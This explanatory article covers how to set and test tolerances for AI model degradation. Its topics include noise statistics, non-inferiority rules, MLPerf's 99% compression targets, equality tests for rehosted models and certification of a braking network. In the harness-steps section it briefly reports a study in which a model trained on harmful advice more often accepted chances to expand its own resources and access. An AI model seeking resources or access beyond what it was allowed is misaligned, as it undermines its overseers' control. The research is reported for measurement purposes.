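# When a deployed AI model gets worse under stress: telling expected degradation from unacceptable failure, and how the limits are set

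## What a tolerance is and how a test harness reaches a verdict

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers normally measure how well it works before they release it, but in use it meets harder conditions than it did in that test, such as noisier inputs, different users or heavier traffic. The operator may also run a compressed copy to save money. Performance usually falls, and some decline is ordinary and no reason to stop anything. The operator has to decide, preferably in advance, how much decline means the model no longer does its job. The problem is much the same for language models, automatic brakes, bank risk models, medical software and robotaxis.

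Suppose a model answers 80% of its test questions correctly, but only 77% when an engineer adds typing errors to questions of the same kind. Whether the model has failed depends on how large a drop its owner had agreed to accept and on how many questions each percentage is based on. Often these don't settle the matter, and the verdict then depends on who has to prove that the drop is or isn't acceptable.

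### The terms

The typing errors are a *stressor*, a condition that makes the model's task harder than in its reference test. The 80% is the *baseline*, the performance measured under stated reference conditions. *Degradation* is any fall from the baseline, here 3 points, whether or not it is acceptable. The *tolerance* is the largest degradation, or the highest failure rate, that the owner accepts in advance. A *failure* is degradation beyond the tolerance, or a single act of a kind that no tolerance covers. The 3-point fall is therefore a failure if the tolerance is 2 points, but not if it is 5. (This treats the percentages as exact, which they aren't.) A *harmful shift* is a change in the incoming data that raises the model's error by more than the tolerance.

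A drop from 80% to 77% is 3 percentage points but 3.75% of the baseline, so a contract that allows "a 3% loss" is ambiguous unless it specifies which measure it uses. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, divides performance under stress by the baseline and warns that a very small baseline makes the ratio unstable. Liu studies people who receive bad advice from an AI, not AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to models. Liu's caution that such a score means little without the task, the baseline, the stressor and the period of observation also applies. The period matters because a brief dip and a lasting collapse can have the same lowest point.

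An alarm is either a *warning*, which calls for investigation, or a *critical alert*, which calls for immediate action, such as rollback to the previous version or shutdown. An alarm that goes off while the model is within tolerance is a *false alarm*. If the model is outside tolerance and no alarm goes off, that is a *missed failure*. Without more data, making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed failures but increases false alarms.

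### The steps of a harness

A *test harness* is the software and rules that apply stressors, score the model and return a verdict. It works in a fixed order, and much can go wrong before the statistical analysis begins.

1. Fix the conditions: model version, settings, questions, stressor, scoring rule and tolerance. Settings can decide the verdict on their own. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model still declined chances to expand its own resources and access. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it declined 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on sound advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights came out 30.4 points worse. A harness that tested only the first setting would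 have passed the model, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have deployed something nobody had tested.

2. Measure the baseline, on the same equipment and close to the same time as the stressed run. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. That is the whole of the drop from 80% to 77%, with no stressor at all. The choice of reference matters too. Kaplan compared the harmfully trained model with one trained on correct advice, since any further training can shift behaviour and only the harmful content was of interest.

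3. Apply the stressor at a stated strength. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used contradiction as the stressor: a model answers a question, another model argues against the answer, and the first one answers again. The open model Qwen3-8B gave up between 17% and 61% of its correct answers, depending on which of eleven challengers did the arguing. "Holds up under contradiction" is therefore an empty claim until someone names the challenger.

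4. Score both runs with the same scorer. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text. The score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 0.232 to 0.566 without a change to a single word of the model's output.

5. Compute the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores.

6. Compare the difference, with its uncertainty, to the tolerance.

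7. Assign a grade, which may be a pass, a warning or a critical alert.

8. Trigger the action attached to that grade. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a ladder that rises with severity, from extra logging through pausing and asking a human to blocking the action or isolating the system. Some systems have a *fallback*, a reduced mode that they enter by design when they can no longer work normally. Before a release the action can be simpler. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, keep the old model unchanged and return to it whenever the new one does not pass.

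A team that responds to a failed test by adjusting the model and retesting it on the same questions will eventually get a pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidate models, all beyond the tolerance. When they tested each model at the ordinary threshold and released any that passed, a harmful model got through in 97.5% of trials. Correcting the threshold for the number of candidates reduced that to 3.0%. In their procedure, a repaired model counts as a new attempt and needs either new data or a plan for repeated testing set in advance.

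### Floors, relative limits and banned acts

The model in the example fails an absolute floor ("never below 80%") but, if one takes the numbers at face value, passes a relative limit ("no more than 5 points below the baseline").

A floor makes sense where the job determines what is good enough, but it doesn't measure how far the model has fallen from its baseline. A model with a baseline of 95% can lose 15 points before it reaches a floor of 80%, and a loss that large very likely means something broke. A floor set at the baseline is too strict, because a model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% will score below 80% on roughly half its runs, even without stress.

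The relative limit catches the sudden loss, but it moves with its baseline. If the operator measures a new baseline after every update, five updates that each lower the score by 4 points all pass a 5-point limit, even though the model falls from 80% to 60%. The operator can prevent this by comparing each update with the original baseline or by adding a fixed floor below the relative limit.

In practice, no model can meet a relative limit of zero. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a release gate for language-model agents in credit pipelines that lets a new version get wrong up to 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right. This allows for run-to-run noise, because any change that alters the output on a case can turn a correct answer wrong by chance.

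Both kinds of limit usually apply to an average, and an average can rise while some group of users gets worse results. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a separate tolerance for every "slice" of the data, such as a task, a language or a customer group, and a new model has to meet every one.

Averages also weight all errors equally. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and they note that for agents (AI systems that use tools and take actions) most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in a thousand tasks, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, too small a drop for any tolerance on accuracy to catch. The owner has to ban such acts explicitly, so that one occurrence counts as a failure. The limit on the average covers losses of quality that involve no banned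 act, like those of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 and 2026.

### How much of a fall is noise

A test score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that could have been there instead. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of that share (the typical size of the sampling error) is

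√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. A fall is the difference between two such scores from separate runs, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 5 points. The measured fall of 3 points is therefore compatible with anything from a true fall of 8 points to a true gain of 2.

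On two runs of 500 questions, then, a 3-point fall is close to invisible. If the true fall is 3 points, a test at the usual 5% significance level will detect it about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the figure Kaplan uses for the smallest detectable drift. It is the sum of 1.96, which guards against false alarms, and 0.84, which buys the 80%. With 500 questions per run the smallest detectable fall is therefore about 7 points. For 3 points the sum runs

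n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,800 questions per run,

where 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, taken for both runs. Precision gets expensive quickly, because halving the detectable fall takes four times as many questions. Detecting 1.5 points would take about 11,000 per run.

Fewer questions are needed if both runs use the same ones. The analyst can then compare the runs question by question, and differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. The remaining variation depends on the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and the median disagreement was 12%. At that rate, about 1,050 shared questions are enough to detect a 3-point fall. Miller gets 969 in a worked example with somewhat different assumptions. These counts are only a guide, because typing errors may well change more answers than compression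 does.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent, which isn't true of many tests. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one. A harness that asks ten questions about each of fifty passages has the equivalent of between 50 and 500 independent observations, depending on how strongly the answers about each passage are correlated.

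Language models add their own noise, since most of them choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, the scores from two runs of one unchanged model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

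A harness can also check its own noise estimate. Kaplan ran each of 40 model versions twice, changing nothing between the two runs, so the true difference was always zero. On the main set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 10 cases, the intervals would have been too narrow and every verdict based on them would have been suspect.

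### Who has to prove what

The earlier measured fall of 3 points, give or take 5, has an interval from −2 to 8. With a tolerance of 5, two rules give different results on the same data. One raises an alarm only on proven harm, meaning that the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, so it raises no alarm here. The other approves only on proven safety, meaning that the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, so it does not approve. The table adds the naive rule, which compares the measured number with the tolerance and ignores the uncertainty.

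| Measured fall (points) | 95% interval | Number alone | Alarm only on proven harm | Approve only on proven safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a gain) | −6 to 4 | pass | silent | approve |
| 3 | −2 to 8 | pass | silent | refuse |
| 6 | 1 to 11 | fail | silent | refuse |
| 11 | 6 to 16 | fail | alarm | refuse |

With 500 questions per run, the proven-harm rule raises an alarm only if the measured score falls by more than 10 points, while the proven-safety rule approves a model only if its stressed score is at least as good as the baseline. For a measured fall between 0 and 10 points, the verdict depends on which rule is used. If the true fall is 8 points, well past the tolerance, the proven-harm rule misses it in nearly four out of five tests. The proven-safety rule would approve that model in less than one test in a thousand, but it would also reject a model that had lost nothing about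 half the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three rules in simulation on a model with 32 slices, one of them just beyond its tolerance, and 512 examples per slice. The proven-harm rule, which releases a model unless it detects harm, released this one in 99.7% of trials, the naive rule in about 41%, and the proven-safety rule in 2.6%. This is a hard case because the excess over the tolerance was tiny, and releasing the model would arguably do little harm. In their other calculation, the new model is 20 points worse than the old one, with a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. The proven-harm rule still releases it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the proven-safety rule. Because a noisier test is easier to pass under the proven-harm rule, developers have an incentive to use fewer test questions.

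Drug regulators met this problem earlier. When a trial cannot ethically include a placebo, the makers of a new drug may try to show that it is not much worse than an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the new drug is worse than the old one by a margin M or more:

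H₀: C − T ≥ M, against H₁: C − T < M,

where C is the effect of the old drug, T that of the new one, and the sponsor specifies M in advance. The trial succeeds if the upper end of the 95% interval for C − T lies below M. This is the proven-safety rule, and statisticians call it a non-inferiority test. In *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) the same null hypothesis, that the candidate is unacceptably worse, serves for comparing prediction models.

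In one of the outcomes in the FDA's guidance, the interval for how much worse the new drug is lies entirely above zero and entirely below the limit, M. The drug passes even though it is significantly worse. Expected degradation in a model under stress is similar: performance has clearly fallen, but by less than the limit. A significant drop therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model failed, just as finding no significant difference doesn't mean that it is safe.

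Under the guidance, the margin M can also be no larger than the whole known effect of the old drug, since otherwise a useless drug could pass, and the FDA usually expects a smaller margin. A model might be compared with the tool it replaced. If that tool scored 76%, a tolerance of more than 4 points on a baseline of 80% would let a model pass even if it was worse than the tool. Beyond that limit, statistics is little help in deciding how large a tolerance should be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

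A non-inferiority test can make any two models look alike if it is too easy or its scorer is too blunt. The FDA therefore requires evidence of what it calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to show a difference if there is one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, applies a similar check to language models by including versions with a known loss and checking whether the instrument detects them. In that study, a version of a model counted as equivalent to the original only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 0.3 rating points on a seven-point scale, a bound chosen before the run. Setting a bound in advance is far from standard practice. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

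Inconclusive results are fairly common in real evaluations. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) examines whether a tool that inserts reference material into a model's prompt hurts answers to questions outside the tool's field. In the worst case, where the tool inserted material by mistake, scores on a scale from 0 to 5 changed by −0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The margin was 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish a loss, but it also extends far past the margin, so the result doesn't establish equivalence. The estimate came from only 40 pairs of answers. The paper claims no more than this, and "no regression detected, equivalence not established" is the right way to report such a result.

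Which rule to use depends on what happens by default. Before a release there is usually an old model that still works, so rejecting the new one only causes delay, and it is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer. That delay can be long. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on public images of handwritten digits, the strict rule kept the old model in every run because there was never enough data to certify a new one. But if a monitor shut down a running system whenever an hour's data failed to prove safety, the system would hardly run. The two grades of alarm avoid this. Proven harm triggers a critical alert, while an interval that straddles the tolerance triggers a warning, and the first response to a warning is to collect more data. In the running example, about 3,100 questions per run would be enough to show that a measured fall of 3 points is within a tolerance of 5.

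A *certificate*, which can be issued under the proven-safety rule, is a statement that the model stayed within a stated tolerance, over a stated range of conditions, with a stated confidence. It does not apply outside that range, and according to Pan and colleagues, it needs renewal when the model, its data or its tools change.

### When no failure turns up

For banned acts there is no average to compare. The harness runs n trials, the act never occurs, and the owner would like to conclude that it never will. Suppose the true rate is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly

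p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. No failures in n trials leaves a true rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It is a good approximation for samples larger than about 30. With fewer trials it is better to solve the equation exactly.

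*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an example in which an evaluation system produced no false detections on 20 components. The exact upper confidence limit on the false detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand, so the verdict was "safety confirmed". With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would not have passed, because passing would have required 29 trials without a false detection.

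When the harm is serious, a model can pass a test with no failures and still have an unacceptable failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. No harmful answers to 520 prompts still allows a true rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. None in 2,100, the largest test suite in that review, allows one in 701. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts, a suite of 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers 73% of the time, and it takes almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. In a service with a million requests a day, such a model would give about a thousand harmful answers a day, if users' requests resembled the test prompts.

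The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the detector catches the failure when it happens. Five hundred rewordings of one prompt are closer to one independent trial than to 500. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered, and for how long.

The number of trials needed becomes an obstacle when failures are very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates trials on conditions where failures are more likely, such as corrupted memory, faulty tools or planted instructions. This finds failures sooner, but it measures the failure rate only under those conditions. Converting that to a rate for ordinary use requires knowing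 how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

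## Compressed and rehosted models: a fixed pass mark of 99% or 99.9%

Compression is a stressor that operators apply themselves, to save money, unlike noisy inputs or heavy traffic. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released for others to run, has about 70 billion of them. They take up 280 gigabytes at 32 bits each, 140 at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. With fewer bits per weight, the model needs fewer chips, and it often answers faster because the chips have to read the weights from memory at every step of writing an answer. AMD reports that, on this model, its MI355X chip with 4-bit numbers produces 2.7 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per second as its MI325X with 8-bit numbers. The chips differ, so lower precision probably accounts for only part of the gain.

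Some loss of accuracy is normal when a model's weights are stored in fewer bits, because each weight has to be rounded. Eight bits can represent 256 values, while four bits can represent only 16. If a group of weights runs from −1 to 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced, rounding to 4 bits can move a weight by up to 0.07, compared with 0.004 at 8 bits. Most of these errors cancel out. But where two possible next words are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word.

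Moving a model to different software can also reduce its accuracy. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, give the example of SSD-MobileNet, a small model that finds objects in pictures. Its score fell from 23.1% to 22.3% when it was converted from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, because the mobile version handles overlapping boxes around one object differently. That is a loss of 3.5% of the baseline score from a change many engineers would call routine.

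### A speed contest with an accuracy floor

The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests in which chipmakers and cloud companies compete. Each test specifies a model, a data set and a minimum accuracy score. Without that minimum, whoever compressed the model most would win.

In the closed division, which is meant to compare hardware and software on equal terms, every company must run the same model as the reference implementation, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The original rules, as Reddi and colleagues describe them, let companies store the weights in fewer bits and use a small, fixed data set to adjust the rounding. Companies may not delete weights or retrain the model to recover lost accuracy.

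A traffic generator called LoadGen then tests the system in two modes. In accuracy mode it sends every question in the data set, and a script scores the logged answers and compares the result with the target. In performance mode it sends only as many questions as it needs to measure speed. MLCommons' *Question Answering using Bert-Large* gives a separate command for each mode, and a valid submission needs both runs. There is no warning grade for a near miss, so a system that doubles its speed but narrowly misses the accuracy target has no valid speed result in this division.

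The speed run also limits how slowly a system may respond under heavy load. In the server test, requests arrive at random, and the result is the highest request rate the system can handle while still answering on time. For the language model DeepSeek-R1, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and later tokens must average no more than 80 milliseconds each, both at the 99th percentile.

Because accuracy and speed are measured in separate runs, a system could give accurate answers in the accuracy run and worse ones in the speed run. This problem became more serious in v6.0, the April 2026 round, which added OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The test for this model was the first in the suite to use different data for the two runs (MLCommons, 2026). The accuracy run uses hard problems in mathematics, science and programming at high reasoning effort, while the speed run uses summaries of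 medical articles at low effort.

MLCommons added two checks to close the gap. The first scores answers while the system runs in performance mode, but only on the science questions, because using all three subjects would have taken too much computing. The second requires the average answer length in the speed run to stay within 10% of the reference, since a system can save work by cutting its answers short.

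These rules do not protect a buyer who relies on results from the open division, where companies can change or retrain the model. Dell Technologies, writing about an earlier round, notes that the accuracy limits do not apply there. AMD's 4-bit result came from the open division, although AMD says it met all the closed division's rules.

### Where the 99% came from

Reddi and colleagues based the targets on advice from users and engineers, and on what compression could achieve. Companies expected to run many models at 8 bits, and feasibility studies had shown that 8-bit versions could stay within about 1% of the 32-bit original without retraining. The benchmark then required almost every model to do so.

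This is a weak basis for a tolerance if the tolerance is meant to reflect how much harm a loss of accuracy would do. Reddi and colleagues point out that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for identifying cat photos and risky for detecting pedestrians. The benchmark isn't tied to a particular use, though. It needs a limit that stops companies from sacrificing accuracy for speed and that most honest entrants can meet, and 99% meets both requirements.

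Take ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The 32-bit reference model gets 76.46% of 50,000 test images right, or about 38,230. The target is 99% of that score:

0.99 × 76.46% ≈ 75.70%.

A compressed version can make about 382 more errors than the original and still pass. The original already makes about 11,770 errors, so this is an increase of only 3%.

Two small models designed for phones could not meet the limit because they lost an amount of accuracy at 8 bits that Reddi and colleagues considered unacceptable. The organisers retrained both MobileNet models so that the weights would survive rounding better, gave entrants ready-made 8-bit versions, and allowed MobileNet's image classifier a loss of 2% instead of 1%. For SSD-MobileNet, they also lowered the required score to 22.0, which the converted version would meet with its score of 22.3. They made these changes openly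 and before the contest, which is much better than making them afterwards, but the changes confirm that feasibility had a large part in setting the limit.

All the targets in that first round were 99% or 98% of the reference. Later rounds added a stricter 99.9% target, which on ResNet-50 would reduce the permitted extra errors from 382 to 38.

### The language-model targets of 2026

The latest round, v6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with a record 30 organisations taking part, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). NVIDIA lists the accuracy targets beside its own results, and the floors in the last column follow from those targets.

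| Model | Reference score | Target | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.91% exact answers | 99% | 81.09% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.13% over three test sets | 99% | 82.30% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.43 (ROUGE-1) | 99.9% | 44.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.99 (ROUGE-1) | 99% and 99.9% | 42.56 and 42.94 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with an answer written beforehand. The Llama models also have targets for two related scores, which measure shared word pairs and longer shared sequences. Their output must be more than 90% as long as the reference. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA gives a range of 90% to 110%, which also catches output that is too long.

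The 99% and 99.9% targets apply to different measures here, so the 99.9% target isn't necessarily ten times as strict. If a compressed model drops the word "not" from a summary, the meaning reverses but the ROUGE score hardly changes. An exact-answer score on mathematics problems would count a comparable slip as an error. A 99.9% target on a measure that misses such errors may therefore let through more damage than a 99% target on one that catches them.

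The pass mark also makes no allowance for sampling error in the measured score. For DeepSeek-R1, the permitted loss is 0.82 points on a data set of 4,388 questions. If the compressed and original models disagree on 12% of questions, Singh's median, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores would be about 1 point either way, which is more than the permitted loss. To show reliably that a model with no true loss was within 0.82 points on questions of this kind, a tester would need about 14,000 questions. A 99.9% target on the same test would require about 1.4 million.

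All entrants answer the same questions, and the rule applies to their scores on those questions. Sampling error therefore matters less for the contest than for a buyer who reads "99% of reference accuracy" as a promise about other questions. MLPerf does at least state its margin in advance, whereas the claims that Singh reviewed came without one.

### What a relative limit hides

A relative limit of 99% protects 99% of the correct answers. The user usually notices the wrong ones. If the reference accuracy is a and the model has to keep a share r of it, the number of errors can grow by a factor of

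1 + (1 − r) × a / (1 − a).

The last part of the formula, a / (1 − a), is the number of correct answers for each wrong one. It gets very large for a good model.

| Reference accuracy | Floor at 99% | Errors per 10,000 before | Errors per 10,000 at the floor | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.50% | 5,000 | 5,050 | 1.01 |
| 76.46% | 75.70% | 2,354 | 2,430 | 1.03 |
| 95% | 94.05% | 500 | 595 | 1.19 |
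| 99% | 98.01% | 100 | 199 | 1.99 |
| 99.9% | 98.90% | 10 | 110 | 10.99 |

If the target is 99% of the original accuracy, a model that starts at 99% can fall to 98.01% and still pass. Its errors nearly double, and so does the work of anyone who corrects them by hand. With a 99.9% target, the floor would be 98.90% and errors would grow by about 10%.

This can happen in the current round with the speech recogniser Whisper. NVIDIA gives its reference as a word error rate of 2.07% and its targets as 99% and 99.9%. If the 99% applies to accuracy (100% minus the error rate), the error rate can rise to 3.05%, or nearly 50% more errors. If it applied to the error rate itself, the limit would be about 2.09%. Anyone who copies such a target into a contract should state the highest permitted error rate.

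Limiting the growth in errors instead has the opposite weakness, because it is too loose for weak models. If errors may grow by 10%, a model with 99% accuracy could fall only to 98.9%, but one with 50% accuracy could fall to 45% and lose a tenth of its correct answers. The limit on errors makes more sense for a model that is already very good, but for a weak one it is probably better to limit the loss of correct answers.

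The total also gives little information about which answers changed. The 382 extra errors on ResNet-50 are a net figure, so the compressed model might get 1,000 images wrong that the original got right and correct 618 of the original's mistakes. The errors could also be concentrated in a few categories. The test has 50 images per category, so with 382 extra errors the model could get every image in seven categories wrong and still pass. Separate limits for each slice of the data, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would catch that.

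### Checking a model that someone else runs

An MLPerf result applies to the machine and software that a company submitted. Digital Matters points out that entrants tune their systems for the test, and that a cloud service adds its own queues and limits. Many people use open-weight models (those with published weights) through outside hosts, and they cannot see what the host is running. The host may have compressed the model further, formatted the prompts differently or capped the length of answers, while still listing the model under the same name.

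A checker can rent or build a reference copy from the published weights, at a stated precision, and send the same prompts with the same settings to both the copy and the rehosted model. Because even two faithful copies will often word their answers differently, the checker has to collect several answers per prompt from each and test whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. Their null hypothesis is that the host and the reference produce the same distribution of answers. The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only a rule for scoring how similar two texts are, such as the share of positions at which their characters match. If x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ answers from the host, and k the similarity score, then

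MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If both sides run the same model, answers from different sides should be as similar as answers from the same side, and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference answers, 0.58 within the host's, and 0.55 between the two sets. The result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To test whether 0.08 is more than chance, a checker can shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two sides many times and recompute the result each time. If hardly any shuffles reach 0.08, the host is serving something different.

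With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of deliberate changes, including compression, so it missed a typical change about one time in four. Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Chance does not explain this result, because at a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two alarms would be expected if all 31 hosts ran the published weights unchanged. Hosts change their software often, so the count may no longer hold.

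The eleven hosts that deviated are not necessarily all bad, because the test has a tolerance of zero. With enough samples, it would flag an 8-bit copy that easily passes MLPerf's 99% target, or a host that adds a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) even if the answers were just as good. A test on short passages of text may also miss a serious fault that affects only long conversations or only requests that use tools.

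In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, introduced its K2 Vendor Verifier after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools unreliably on some outside hosts. To use a tool, such as a search engine, a model writes a request in a fixed format, or schema, and software carries it out. The verifier sends a set of test requests to each host and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service.

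One of its metrics uses an F1 score to measure how closely the host's copy matches Moonshot's service in when it calls a tool. F1 penalises both missing and superfluous calls. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 requests and the host's copy on 480, with 420 in common, F1 is 2 × 420 / (500 + 480), or 86%. A perfect score is an unrealistic pass mark, because random word choice would prevent even two runs of Moonshot's own service from matching fully. A sensible pass mark would be some margin below the measured F1 between two such runs.

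The other metric is the share of tool calls that fit the schema. There is much less reason to be lenient here, because a call in the wrong format usually fails, and a drop that would be trivial on a question-and-answer test can make an agent unusable. If errors are independent and one bad call ruins the task, a task with 20 calls succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) when 99% of calls are valid, and 98% of the time when 99.9% are valid.

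The broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, which followed in 2026, adds ordinary benchmarks, including competition mathematics with long answers and tests of image input. This makes it closer to MLPerf because it scores tasks that people care about, and it can catch faults that a check of tool calls would miss. But Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it competes with the hosts it grades. An outside checker with the published weights could avoid that conflict.

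For a customer, the two kinds of test work best in sequence. The equality test costs little and needs no answer key, so it can run every day, and a detected difference is reason for a warning. A second test then informs the decision whether to change hosts. It runs the customer's own tasks on both the host and the reference model and compares the drop in score with a margin set in advance. A margin of 3 points needs only about a thousand shared questions, but few customers could afford the testing needed to hold a host to 99.9%. A company that serves its own model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does with Claude, is in a better position because it has the reference model and plenty of traffic to compare.

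## An automatic braking network certified against a stated failure rate

MLPerf's organisers set their 99% target largely by what 8-bit compression could achieve. The limit for an automatic emergency brake, which stops the car when it detects a pedestrian on camera, should instead depend on how many missed pedestrians people are prepared to accept. Whether a given network meets that limit is a different question. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify networks that treats the two questions separately, and uses a braking system as its example.

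### Who decides and who measures

In the certification procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, such as images with a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer then tests the network on a sample of inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. Under the proven-safety rule, the network gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

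The work is split this way because no measurement can produce the limit. A test might show that a brake misses one pedestrian in 100,000, but not whether that is acceptable. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. If developers make this decision themselves through their design choices, nobody else can see or contest it. If the limit is public, an outside assessor can check the certificate by repeating the test, without access to the network's weights. The European Union's AI Act requires evidence that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, but Levy and Perl point out that it gives no number for what is acceptable.

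They model their approach on aviation, where engineers following a guideline called ARP 4754 go through an aircraft's functions, work out how critical each one is, and assign it an acceptable failure probability. For critical functions such as flight control, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

Aviation doesn't apply the one-in-a-billion limit to every part. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) give the example of jet engines, which are known to fail sometimes. The manufacturer calculates the mean time between failures and uses it in a safety analysis of the whole system. By the same logic, a camera network could be allowed to fail more often than the whole braking system if a radar backs it up. Levy and Perl apply the limit to the vision system itself. No authority has set that limit for car brakes, and they borrow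 it from aviation to show how the procedure would work.

### From a perturbed picture to a failure rate

The method's notation is easy to misread because the same symbols have different meanings. Levy and Perl use δ for both the acceptable failure probability (10⁻⁹) and a confidence threshold inside the test, which was 0.6 in the original experiments. In a related tool, δ is a permitted change in confidence, set at 0.07. The symbol ε is sometimes a number, the largest permitted change to an input, and sometimes a set of conditions such as glare. Writing "failure limit" and "confidence threshold" in words is safer.

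The test is RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). It estimates how often random disturbances would make a network misread a particular image, and needs only the network's outputs.

1. Perturb the image. Levy and Katz typically made 1,000 copies and changed the pixel values in each at random, by no more than 0.04.

2. Record the highest wrong confidence. The network gives every possible label a confidence score. If a copy of a pedestrian image gets 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "road sign" and 0.05 for "empty road", RoMA records 0.40. A copy counts as a failure only if this number passes the confidence threshold, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. That makes sense in a cockpit. It makes less sense for an emergency brake, which has no time to ask anyone.

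3. Test whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. RoMA uses the Anderson-Darling test, which pays particular attention to the tails. If the scores fail, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the scores as normal as possible, and tests them again. If they still fail, RoMA gives no result for that image.

4. Read off the tail probability. The distance from the mean to the threshold, in standard deviations, is z = (threshold − mean) / standard deviation, and the normal curve gives the share of scores beyond that point.

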